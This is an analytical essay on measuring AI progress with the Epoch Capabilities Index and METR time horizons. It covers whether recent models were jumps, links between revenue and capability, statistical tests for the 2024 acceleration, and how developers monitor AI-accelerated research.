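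The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows the effect of a threshold. Planes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles. Grace estimates that if a plane had been able to cross in 1903 at the Wright brothers' speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, but by 1919 planes were far ahead. Benchmarks that give credit only for a complete solution can have the same effect. A model may get steadily better at nine steps of a ten-step task while its score stays at zero, then start to pass when it masters the tenth.

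### Was GPT-6 Astra a jump?

Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The choice of earlier record to compare it with determines whether that was a jump.

| Earlier record | Score | Gain to Astra | Time needed at 14 points a year | Time that passed | Jump |
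|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 162 | 5 points | 130 days | 133 days | −3 days |
| June 2026 (Claude Fable 5) | 162.5 | 4.5 points | 117 days | 86 days | 31 days |
| Two days before Astra | 165 | 2 points | 52 days | 2 days | 50 days |

Measured from April, Astra's gain took 4.4 months and equaled 4.3 months of progress, so there was no jump. AI Impacts' formula uses the most recent record as the starting point, which gives a jump of 50 days.

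The answers differ because the records in between were behind the trend. On a line that rises 14 points a year from the April record, the record of 165 came 53 days late and Astra came 3 days late. The 50-day jump is the difference between these delays, and it brought the frontier almost back to the line.

AI Impacts subtracts the years that passed so that catching up to the old trend doesn't count as a jump. Suppose the technology has been improving by 2 units a year, stalls at 600 units for 50 years, and then reaches 700. The gain is worth 50 years of progress at the old rate and took 50 years, so the jump is zero. The old trend would have reached 700 by the same date.

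However, this rule fails if there is a minor record during the pause. If the record rises to 601 in year 49, the step to 700 a year later is worth 49.5 years. Subtracting the one-year wait leaves a jump of 48.5 years, even though the technology is exactly where the old trend would have put it. The record set two days before Astra had the same effect on a smaller scale. Measuring each model's distance from a fitted trend line avoids the problem, because the result depends much less on any single earlier model.

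Differences of a few weeks are also well within the margin of error. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9. If we replace 162 with the ends of that interval and treat the other numbers as exact, Astra's jump from April ranges from −78 to 77 days. The true range may be narrower, since both models took many of the same benchmarks and their errors are probably correlated.

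The earlier rate can be even more uncertain than the gain. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 136.6 in September 2024. The previous record, set 84 days earlier, was 130. The frontier had gained 3.8 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to that record, or about 3 points a year, which put o1-mini two years ahead of the trend. But GPT-4's interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score was at the lower end, the earlier rate was 7.2 points a year and o1-mini was about eight months ahead. If it was at the upper end, there had been no progress since GPT-4, and the formula gives no meaningful answer.

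A later record looks more like a real jump. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. Even if the model came out on 11 November, the day of the newsletter, it was nearly four months ahead of that trend, whether one starts from Astra or from the April record.

However, the scores of 167 and 174 may come from different versions of the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in how Epoch AI fits the scores, which can shift the whole scale. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that the results also depend on the number substituted for a perfect score, which is needed because a logistic curve never quite reaches 100%. In log-odds, 99% is 4.6 and 99.9% is 6.9, so this choice could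 matter a lot for the strongest models, which are the most likely to have perfect scores.

### Which changes of scale matter

Expressing a gain in years of progress avoids only part of the question of whether the ECI's intervals mean anything, even though the result is in days or years.

If the trend is linear, stretching or shifting the scale doesn't change how many months of progress a gain represents. Stretching multiplies the gain and the yearly rate by the same factor, and a shift cancels out when one value is subtracted from another. For example, one unit on the original scale of Ho and colleagues is about 24 index points, so Astra's gain of 5 points becomes 0.21 units and the trend becomes 0.58 units a year, which still makes the gain equal to 4.3 months of progress.

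An exponential trend is more restrictive because it needs a scale with a true zero. If we subtract 500 from every value in AI Impacts' example, the level rises from 100 to 300, and 2 units a year is now growth of 2%. The jump then equals about 50 years of progress instead of 81. The ECI's zero is arbitrary, so fitting exponential growth to it would make little sense.

A nonlinear change of scale changes the result even when the trend is linear. Suppose the technology was at 500 units fifty years before it reached 600, which gives the same 2 units a year. If we square every value and draw a straight line through the squares, the earlier gain is 2,200 a year and the new gain is 280,000 in total. The jump grows from 95 years to 122. Transforming the trend line along with the scale restores the original 95 years, but requires knowing on which scale the trend is straight. The measure therefore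 still depends on an assumption about intervals, which the extrapolation makes implicitly.

A backward-looking comparison measures how much earlier another model first reached a given score. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026. The first model to score at least that much was GPT-5.4 Pro, released 133 days earlier. Because the comparison uses only the order of the scores, rescaling them doesn't change the 133-day lag as long as the order stays the same, but errors in the scores can. This method can show how far one developer is behind another, but it doesn't work for a new record, because no earlier model has reached that score.

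The amount of capability in a year of progress also depends on the pace of progress. Epoch AI puts the pace for models without reasoning at 6 points a year. Astra's 5 points would be ten months of progress at that pace, and 4.3 months at 14 points a year. If progress speeds up, later years contain more improvement than earlier ones.

### The case for money

Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in power per dollar. Its cost estimates are very uncertain, but the contrast shows why a measure of technical performance may be a poor guide to economic value.

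Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad summary of progress. The amount customers will pay for an upgrade shows how much the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the new model is. Economic effects are also easier to interpret, since a doubling of unemployment would clearly matter, while it is hard to know whether an ECI of 300 would be alarming. And if AI does transform the world, he expects large economic effects along the way.

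Inflation-adjusted money is a ratio scale, but it measures economic value rather than capability. Lewis accepts that the two can diverge. For example, star footballers can earn many times as much as ordinary professionals without running many times faster.

### Tenfold revenue for 15 points

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, connected revenue to capability in August 2026. It fitted an exponential curve to the ECI and the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer, leaving out chip makers such as Nvidia. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points:

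revenue after / revenue before = 10^(gain in ECI / 15).

A gain of one point therefore goes with about 17% more revenue, and a gain of 4.5 points with a doubling. Astra's 5-point gain since April corresponds to 2.2 times as much revenue.

The group wanted to predict when AI will be so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. It guessed what revenue such a company would have and extrapolated the curve to that level. Because revenue is linked to the ECI instead of the calendar, the forecast can reflect events that change the pace of capability progress, such as slower data centre construction.

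*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports companies' run rates, which are recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. As a rough check on the formula, the table compares the growth in these run rates with the formula's prediction from each company's best ECI score at the time.

| Company and period | Best ECI score | Predicted growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
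| Anthropic, 2025 | 134.3 to 150.0 | 11-fold | 9-fold ($1 billion to $9 billion) |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | 150.0 to 155.0 | 2.2-fold | more than 3-fold |
| OpenAI, August 2025 to August 2026 | 150.0 to 161.7 | 6-fold | about 3-fold ($13 billion to over $40 billion) |

The formula predicts Anthropic's 2025 growth well but overestimates OpenAI's by about a factor of two. This isn't a strict test, because the AI Futures Project fitted the curve to whichever company was leading. But it suggests that a developer's revenue depends on much more than its models' capabilities.

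The good overall fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The ECI has risen roughly in a straight line and revenue has grown roughly exponentially, so an exponential curve would fit them even if neither influenced the other. A period when capability stalled would be more informative because it would show whether revenue stalled too.

The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the relationship between the ECI and revenue to hold unchanged. It assumes revenue now grows five- to sevenfold a year while the ECI rises by 15 points, so each point corresponds to 11% to 14% more revenue rather than 17%. It also acknowledges that the curve leaves out profit margins and the share of computing power companies use to serve customers, and that revenue might not be exponential in the ECI even if those stayed the same.

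As with time horizons, how fast progress looks depends on whether it is measured in amounts or ratios. Anthropic's run rate grew by at least $18 billion in the first quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the company's entire history before that. Measured as a ratio, that growth was at least 1.6 doublings, compared with 3.2 in all of 2025.

### What else moves revenue

Revenue can rise or fall a lot while capability stays the same. The table uses the tenfold-per-15-points formula to convert each of these hypothetical changes into the ECI change it would resemble.

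| Change, with the same models | Revenue | Apparent change in ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many customers | doubles | +4.5 points |
| Prices rise 2.5-fold, same usage | rises 2.5-fold | +6 points |
| A rival forces prices down by half, same usage | halves | −4.5 points |

Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol when Artificial Analysis compared them. Equally capable models can also cost very different amounts to use. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on the Intelligence Index, but Astra cost about 40% as much per task.

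A developer's revenue depends on its lead over rivals as well as on the quality of its models. If three companies release equally good models in the same month, they may have to cut prices. Customers would then get most of the benefit, and revenue would understate the advance. A company with no close rival can keep more of the value, so the same improvement brings in more money.

Revenue also lags behind capability, because businesses need time to test a model, change how they work and sign contracts. If models stopped improving, revenue could keep growing for years as more companies adopted them. This lag makes revenue a poor guide to whether a particular release was a jump in capability. Broader indicators, such as employment, may lag even more. Lewis notes that AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment is still hard to detect.

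Willingness to pay for an upgrade is a better measure than total revenue, at least while the old model remains on sale. The improvement is worth at least the difference in cost per task to a customer who pays more to move from Sol to Astra, and less than that to one who stays with Sol. Observing these choices at several prices would give an estimate of what the upgrade is worth to different customers, but that requires sales figures for each model, not just the company's total revenue.

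## Detecting a change of pace: the reported acceleration of 2024

Both the ECI and METR's time horizon have risen faster since 2024 than before. Forecasts depend heavily on whether that change is real, because extending the recent trend predicts far more capable systems in a few years than extending the older one. But noise often makes a steady trend seem to bend, so researchers need a method for distinguishing a real change of pace from chance.

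### Fitting a line with a bend

A piecewise-linear fit describes a trend with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *d* × max(0, *t* − *τ*).

Here *t* is time and *τ* is the breakpoint. The last term is zero before the breakpoint, so the slope is *b* before it and *b* + *d* after it. For a given breakpoint, ordinary least squares estimates *a*, *b* and *d*. To estimate the breakpoint, a program tries many dates and keeps the one that gives the smallest sum of squared errors.

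Suppose the best scores in years 0 to 6 are 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

| Breakpoint | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|
| None (one straight line) | 1.86 |
| Year 2 | 0.43 |
| Year 3 | 0 |
| Year 4 | 0.43 |

The program picks year 3, with a slope of 1 before it and 2 after it, so the pace has doubled.

Real data are noisy, and a bent line always fits them at least as well as a straight one, even if the pace never changed, because it has more adjustable parameters. Searching for the best date adds to that advantage, since the bend can be placed wherever the noise looks most like a change of pace. The method therefore needs a rule for deciding when a bend is worth reporting. Ho and colleagues compare the two slopes and report an acceleration if the later one exceeds the earlier one by a set factor, such as two.

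### False alarms

Ho and colleagues tested their rule on simulated data. They made the capabilities of simulated models rise in a straight line and then speed up, while the difficulty of the benchmarks rose steadily. They generated benchmark scores from these capabilities and difficulties, and gave the program only the scores.

With moderate noise, the program detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when all models sped up, but took longer when only a quarter of them did. Noise had the largest effect, and raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration hardly mattered, and the program detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one.

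Even when the simulated pace never changed, the program reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. This false alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Some of the quick detections in the other simulations were therefore probably false alarms that happened to come soon after the change in pace.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled in pace, and that the program catches 90% of real doublings. With a false-alarm rate of 38%, an alarm raises the forecaster's probability to 37%. The probability would rise to 62% if the false-alarm rate were 14%, and to 29% if it were 54%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, and suggest that better statistical methods might reduce the false alarms.

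The 38% also doesn't include false alarms from a sudden change in the kind of benchmark that researchers build, because the simulated benchmarks got harder at a steady rate.

### The bend of April 2024

In the real data, Ho and colleagues found a breakpoint in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. This falls just short of the ratio of two that their rule requires for a detection. As a simpler check, they extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, and it slightly underestimated the capability of the next year's models.

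Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* repeated the analysis with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, relaxing the index's usual data requirements to include models from before 2023. The fit uses only the 17 models that set a new record when they came out. The program tried 5,000 possible breakpoints and chose 8 April 2024.

The table compares these results with other estimates. Kwa and colleagues found the change in METR's data in their original study, and Epoch AI later made its own estimate from METR's horizons. The last row comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 update, which fits separate lines to models with and without reasoning.

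| Analysis | Pace before | Pace after | Ratio | Break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | 1.95 | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, 149 models | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 | April 2024 |
| Kwa and colleagues | horizon doubles in 7 months | horizon doubles in 4 months | 1.75 | 2024 |
| Epoch AI, METR's horizons | – | – | 1.4 | October 2024 |
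| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 6.4 points a year | 14.2 points a year | 2.2 | by type of model |

These aren't five independent confirmations. Three of the rows come from successive versions of the same index, and the other two from METR's tasks.

Epoch AI also checked whether the bent line improved the fit enough to justify its extra parameters. It used the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), which fall as the fit gets closer and rise with each added parameter, so lower values are better. The straight line scored 48.8 on AIC and 50.4 on BIC, and the bent line scored 43.6 and 47.0. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line had the lower AIC about 90% of the time and the lower BIC about 80% of the time.

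This is fairly good evidence for a bend, but weaker than it looks from the figures. Both criteria count the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, although searching 5,000 dates for it gives more chance to fit noise than an ordinary parameter would. Counting the breakpoint as two parameters would shrink the gap in BIC from 3.4 to about 0.6.

The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its existence. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the early records don't lie close to any straight line. The frontier rose 14.6 points in the 97 days from Gopher, a DeepMind model of December 2021, to GPT-3.5. It then rose 7.2 points in the year to GPT-4 and only 1.5 points in the next 13 months. If we drop the three oldest records and keep the break at 8 April, the slopes before and after it become 4.5 and 16.0 points a year, and the ratio rises to 3.6. Epoch AI says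 its conclusions don't change substantially without the data from before 2023. That may be true of the conclusion that progress sped up, but the ratio depends a lot on where the series starts.

### Did reasoning models cause it?

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the breakpoint ends on 19 August, so at first sight the acceleration came too early for reasoning models to have caused it.

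A break in April 2024 is compatible with a change that happened in September, because the fit forces its two lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a faster pace, a fitted line that can't jump has to steepen before their release. In Epoch AI's separate trend lines, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models on the day o1-mini came out. Extended backwards, those two lines meet in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed.

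Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight trend shapes, including a straight line, a bent line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and smooth curves such as a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola. Epoch AI fitted each one to the earlier data, measured its errors in predicting the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. More flexible curves have no automatic advantage in this test, because fitting noise makes predictions worse.

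Epoch AI ran the comparison on four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of mathematics, built from individual questions in several benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, the benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems

The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across them, the two separate lines predicted best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several of the smooth curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data don't show whether progress changed abruptly or sped up gradually. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

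The two-line model complicates the comparison because it is the only one of the eight that uses anything besides dates. In the September update, Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as a reasoning model. Reasoning and non-reasoning models therefore overlap for less than six months, and outside that period the labels add little information to the release dates.

Much of the speed-up in 2024 also appears in models that didn't reason before answering. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later. In the following year, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11.1 points, reaching 137.6 with GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year thus combines a flat year with one nearly as fast as the later trend for reasoning models. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in either direction, so the first year may not have been so flat.

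Epoch AI acknowledges that its division is imperfect. In the same few months, developers began to use more computing power to run models and more reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to train them. Some of these changes could have improved ordinary models too.

Two DeepSeek models give cleaner evidence that reasoning training matters. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model trained from the same base, 25 days later. V3 scored 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scored 139.7. The 6.6-point difference equals nearly six months of progress at the recent pace, and new benchmarks can hardly explain it, because the models came out so close together. The gain on METR's tasks is smaller. In the data that Epoch AI reproduces, V3 has a horizon of about 18 minutes and R1 about 27, with widely overlapping intervals. A 6.6-point gain should have nearly tripled the horizon,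 according to the conversion between capability and horizon that Ho and colleagues found. Reasoning training may therefore help more on the ECI's benchmarks than on METR's software tasks.

### The trend in 2026

The September update found that the frontier had risen linearly since the first reasoning models. It rose 13.4 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 12.5 points in the 10 months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Both rates are just under 15 points a year, so there was no sign of further acceleration up to June 2026.

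Epoch AI also published a range that it expects to contain the next record score with 90% probability. For 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the line was at 165.3 and the range was 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives Astra's score as 166, very close to the line.

For 12 November, the fitted line is at 168.0 and the top of the range is 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174, reported in Epoch AI's newsletter, is just inside that range. Adding the three records since June (165, 166 and 174) raises the slope from 14.2 to 15.3 points a year, if all the scores are on the same version of the index. This modest increase depends mainly on Claude Fable 5.2, whose score may come from the new Bayesian fit that Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists under 4 November.

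### Lewis's explanation: the benchmarks changed

Lewis proposes that the benchmarks may have changed rather than the pace of progress. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks, most of them in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. As the new benchmarks enter the ECI, the index gives more weight to these skills, and the scores of models that are good at them rise faster than they would have on the old mix of benchmarks.

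Evaluators design benchmarks around current models (benchmark endogeneity), so the wave of new benchmarks was not a coincidence. New kinds of model and benchmark tend to appear together, which makes the timing of the reported acceleration ambiguous.

If this account is right, the newer benchmarks should also have steeper curves in the ECI's fit, and Lewis finds that they do. The curves for benchmarks released from 2024 on are about 1.5 times as steep as those for older ones, and about twice as steep without regularisation, the penalty that pulls the fitted slopes towards zero.

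The fit estimates each benchmark's slope and allows for it, so steeper benchmarks don't bend the index by themselves. If a benchmark has a slope of 2 and a model's log-odds on it rise by 1, capability rises by 0.5. But if the penalty has shrunk the estimated slope to 1.5, the same scores imply a rise of 0.67, which is a third too much. If all recent progress were overstated by a third and earlier progress weren't, correcting for this would lower the acceleration from 1.95 to about 1.5. This rough calculation suggests that the penalty could account for part of the bend but not all of it.

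The changing mix of subjects would have to explain the rest. If reasoning skills have always improved twice as fast as other skills, and their weight in the index rises from a quarter to three quarters, the index speeds up by a factor of 1.4 even though no skill improves faster than before. The same shift in weights would produce a factor of 1.85 only if reasoning skills had been improving four times as fast as the others since before 2024. A shift in the mix could easily exaggerate an acceleration, but it would produce all of it only under rather extreme assumptions.

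#### The join in METR's tasks

Lewis argues that a similar flaw affects METR's time horizon, whose bend looks like independent support for the acceleration because the measure doesn't use the ECI's benchmarks. METR built its suite by joining short single-step tasks to longer software tasks, and models move from the first group to the second at a score of about 25% in the current suite. Lewis finds that models' scores begin to rise faster over time at about that score.

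Longer tasks might discriminate more sharply because a long task is roughly a chain of short steps that must all succeed, so its success rate is the single-step success rate raised to the power of the number of steps. If a model improves from 90% to 95% on single steps, its success rate on ten-step tasks rises from 35% to 60%. In log-odds, the gain is 0.75 on single steps and 1.02 on ten-step tasks. A model that improves at a constant rate would therefore seem to speed up once its progress depends mainly on the longer tasks.

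Lewis points to several signs of this in METR's results. METR's fitted curves predict more success on short tasks than models achieve, and in the original study, fitting only the longer tasks gave a steeper trend. It would also explain why Claude Opus 4.6's horizon shrinks when all its failures on short tasks are counted as successes.

The scores from METR's original suite also fit his account. Among the models in Epoch AI's copy of the data, GPT-4 had an average score of 0.36 in March 2023, and the best score was only 0.40 in early June 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reached 0.48, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.75 by November 2025. Single-step tasks made up 66 of the suite's 170 tasks (39%). If the average weights all tasks equally, the best score stalled almost exactly at the join between the single-step tasks and the rest, then rose quickly after passing it. However, the ECI was also nearly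 flat between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so a real lull in 2023 could explain the stall equally well.

### Evidence for and against a shared distortion

Lewis reads Epoch AI's cross-checks as support for his explanation. WeirdML has a fairly gentle slope and shows no bend, and because it is a single benchmark, it has no join between old and new tests. In the mathematics index, the only benchmark from before 2024 has a slope 30% to 40% lower than those of the later ones, and Lewis thinks the index's bend may be smaller than the ECI's. He admits he may be seeing what he wants to see in that comparison, and he considers the overall case far from conclusive.

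Epoch AI has another explanation for why no acceleration was detected on WeirdML. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't trained models much for such conditions. There is also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect. The WeirdML results therefore don't show which of the two accounts is right, but they are evidence against the idea that AI progress accelerated on all tasks.

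The two sides partly agree on that point. Epoch AI notes that the measures that show an acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. It warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks that are harder to check. The two sides still disagree about whether progress accelerated even in programming and mathematics, and by how much. The September update keeps the same approach and doesn't test Lewis's explanation.

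It is hard to believe that only the benchmarks changed, because the two DeepSeek models show a large jump in measured capability from one training method, at a time when the set of benchmarks was practically the same for both. But a method that adds 7 points once would raise the trend without changing its slope, and the frontier has kept rising at more than twice the earlier rate for nearly two years. Lewis's explanation is more plausible for part of that sustained increase in the rate than for the jump.

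Nguyen and Fithian's work bears on METR's side of the argument. They found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so horizons pass through that range quickly. In Epoch AI's copy of the data, the leading models crossed most of it between GPT-4, at 5 minutes in March 2023, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 30 minutes. This distortion inflates progress before the bend more than after it, so it can't explain why the horizon grew faster later. The work doesn't refute Lewis either, because its method assumes that all tasks discriminate equally, which he questions.

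They also warn that the current relationship between human time and difficulty may not hold for longer tasks. If METR adds tasks that take several days and they are barely harder than one-day tasks, the horizon will rise sharply when models reach them, which would look like another acceleration on a chart.

### Data that could separate the accounts

The most direct test would be to run old and new models on one fixed set of questions, which would keep the mix of subjects constant. The questions would need to range from ones that GPT-4 could sometimes answer to ones that the latest models still fail, so that no model scores near 0% or 100% overall. The table lists this test and three that need fewer resources.

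| Test | If models sped up | If the benchmarks changed |
|---|---|---|
| All models on one fixed set of questions | Progress bends in 2024 | Progress stays straight |
| Separate indices from benchmarks made before and after 2024 | Both bend | Neither bends |
| METR's longer tasks only | The trend bends | The trend is steeper but straight |
| The ECI without regularisation | The ratio of slopes stays about the same | The ratio shrinks |

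Sparse data limit the tests that need no new model runs. Few models from before 2024 have results on the newer benchmarks, and many recent models score close to 100% on the older ones. Early models failed nearly all of METR's longer tasks, so these tasks barely distinguish those models from one another.

Anyone can still run a fixed set of questions on models with public weights, such as Meta's Llama series and DeepSeek's models, but evaluators need to test closed models before developers withdraw them. Epoch AI already publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics. These would show whether the change of pace differs between two subjects that developers have targeted, but a subject they haven't targeted would be a better test of a general speed-up.

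Simulation could also help quantify Lewis's objection. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, newer benchmarks differed from older ones only in being harder. If researchers also made the newer benchmarks steeper and more focused on reasoning, while holding the pace of progress constant, they could measure how often the method yields a ratio of 1.85 or more.

### Anthropic's test for acceleration

Changes in pace matter to safety teams because AI systems now help with AI research. If these systems greatly speed up that research, new capabilities could arrive faster than developers and governments can prepare for them. Anthropic therefore monitors its research for signs of acceleration, partly by tracking the trend in its own version of the ECI. It reports this trend in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks.

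According to Globaia's summary of a METR assessment dated 5 November 2026, METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has about doubled. METR's benchmark trend is steeper than the one in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. The choice of models can change the result even when the method is the same. The latest models strongly influence a fitted slope because they lie at the end of the line, and outsiders have no results for unreleased models.

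Even a correctly measured doubling in the pace of progress wouldn't show that AI caused it, because a breakthrough by people and one by AI look the same on a chart of capability. If the acceleration of 2024 was real, the most likely cause is a new way of training models, which human researchers developed before AI could do much research on its own.

Computing power is another possible cause. Ho and colleagues separate its contribution from that of better methods with the equation

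*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *C* is capability, *F* is the amount of computation used in training, and *b* rises as training methods improve. From three generations of Llama models they estimate that *k* is about 0.17. By their estimate, better methods add about 0.3 units a year at a fixed amount of computation. That is a little over half of the total pace of 0.55 units, and growth in computation provides the rest.

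| Change | Total pace | Ratio to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods improve twice as fast | 0.85 units a year | 1.5 |
| Training computation grows tenfold a year instead of about 4.4-fold | 0.69 units a year | 1.25 |

AI could double the pace at which methods improve without doubling the slope of the index. The estimate of 0.3 is very uncertain, with a plausible range of about 0.1 to 0.5. Over that range, doubling the pace at which methods improve would multiply the total pace by 1.2 to 1.9, so a test that requires the slope to double would miss all of these cases. Conversely, a company that greatly expands its computing power would see its slope rise even if AI contributed nothing to its research.

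To attribute an acceleration to AI, a company needs evidence from inside the research process. It could compare how long similar projects take with and without AI help, and track staff and computing power to rule out other causes. Asking employees how much AI helps them is easier but less reliable. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the report's conclusion. METR thought Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Its earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that the argument left out how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

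Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites and the monitoring for acceleration. The problem remained in November. Globaia reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached conclusions on it. According to the same summary, METR thinks the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.
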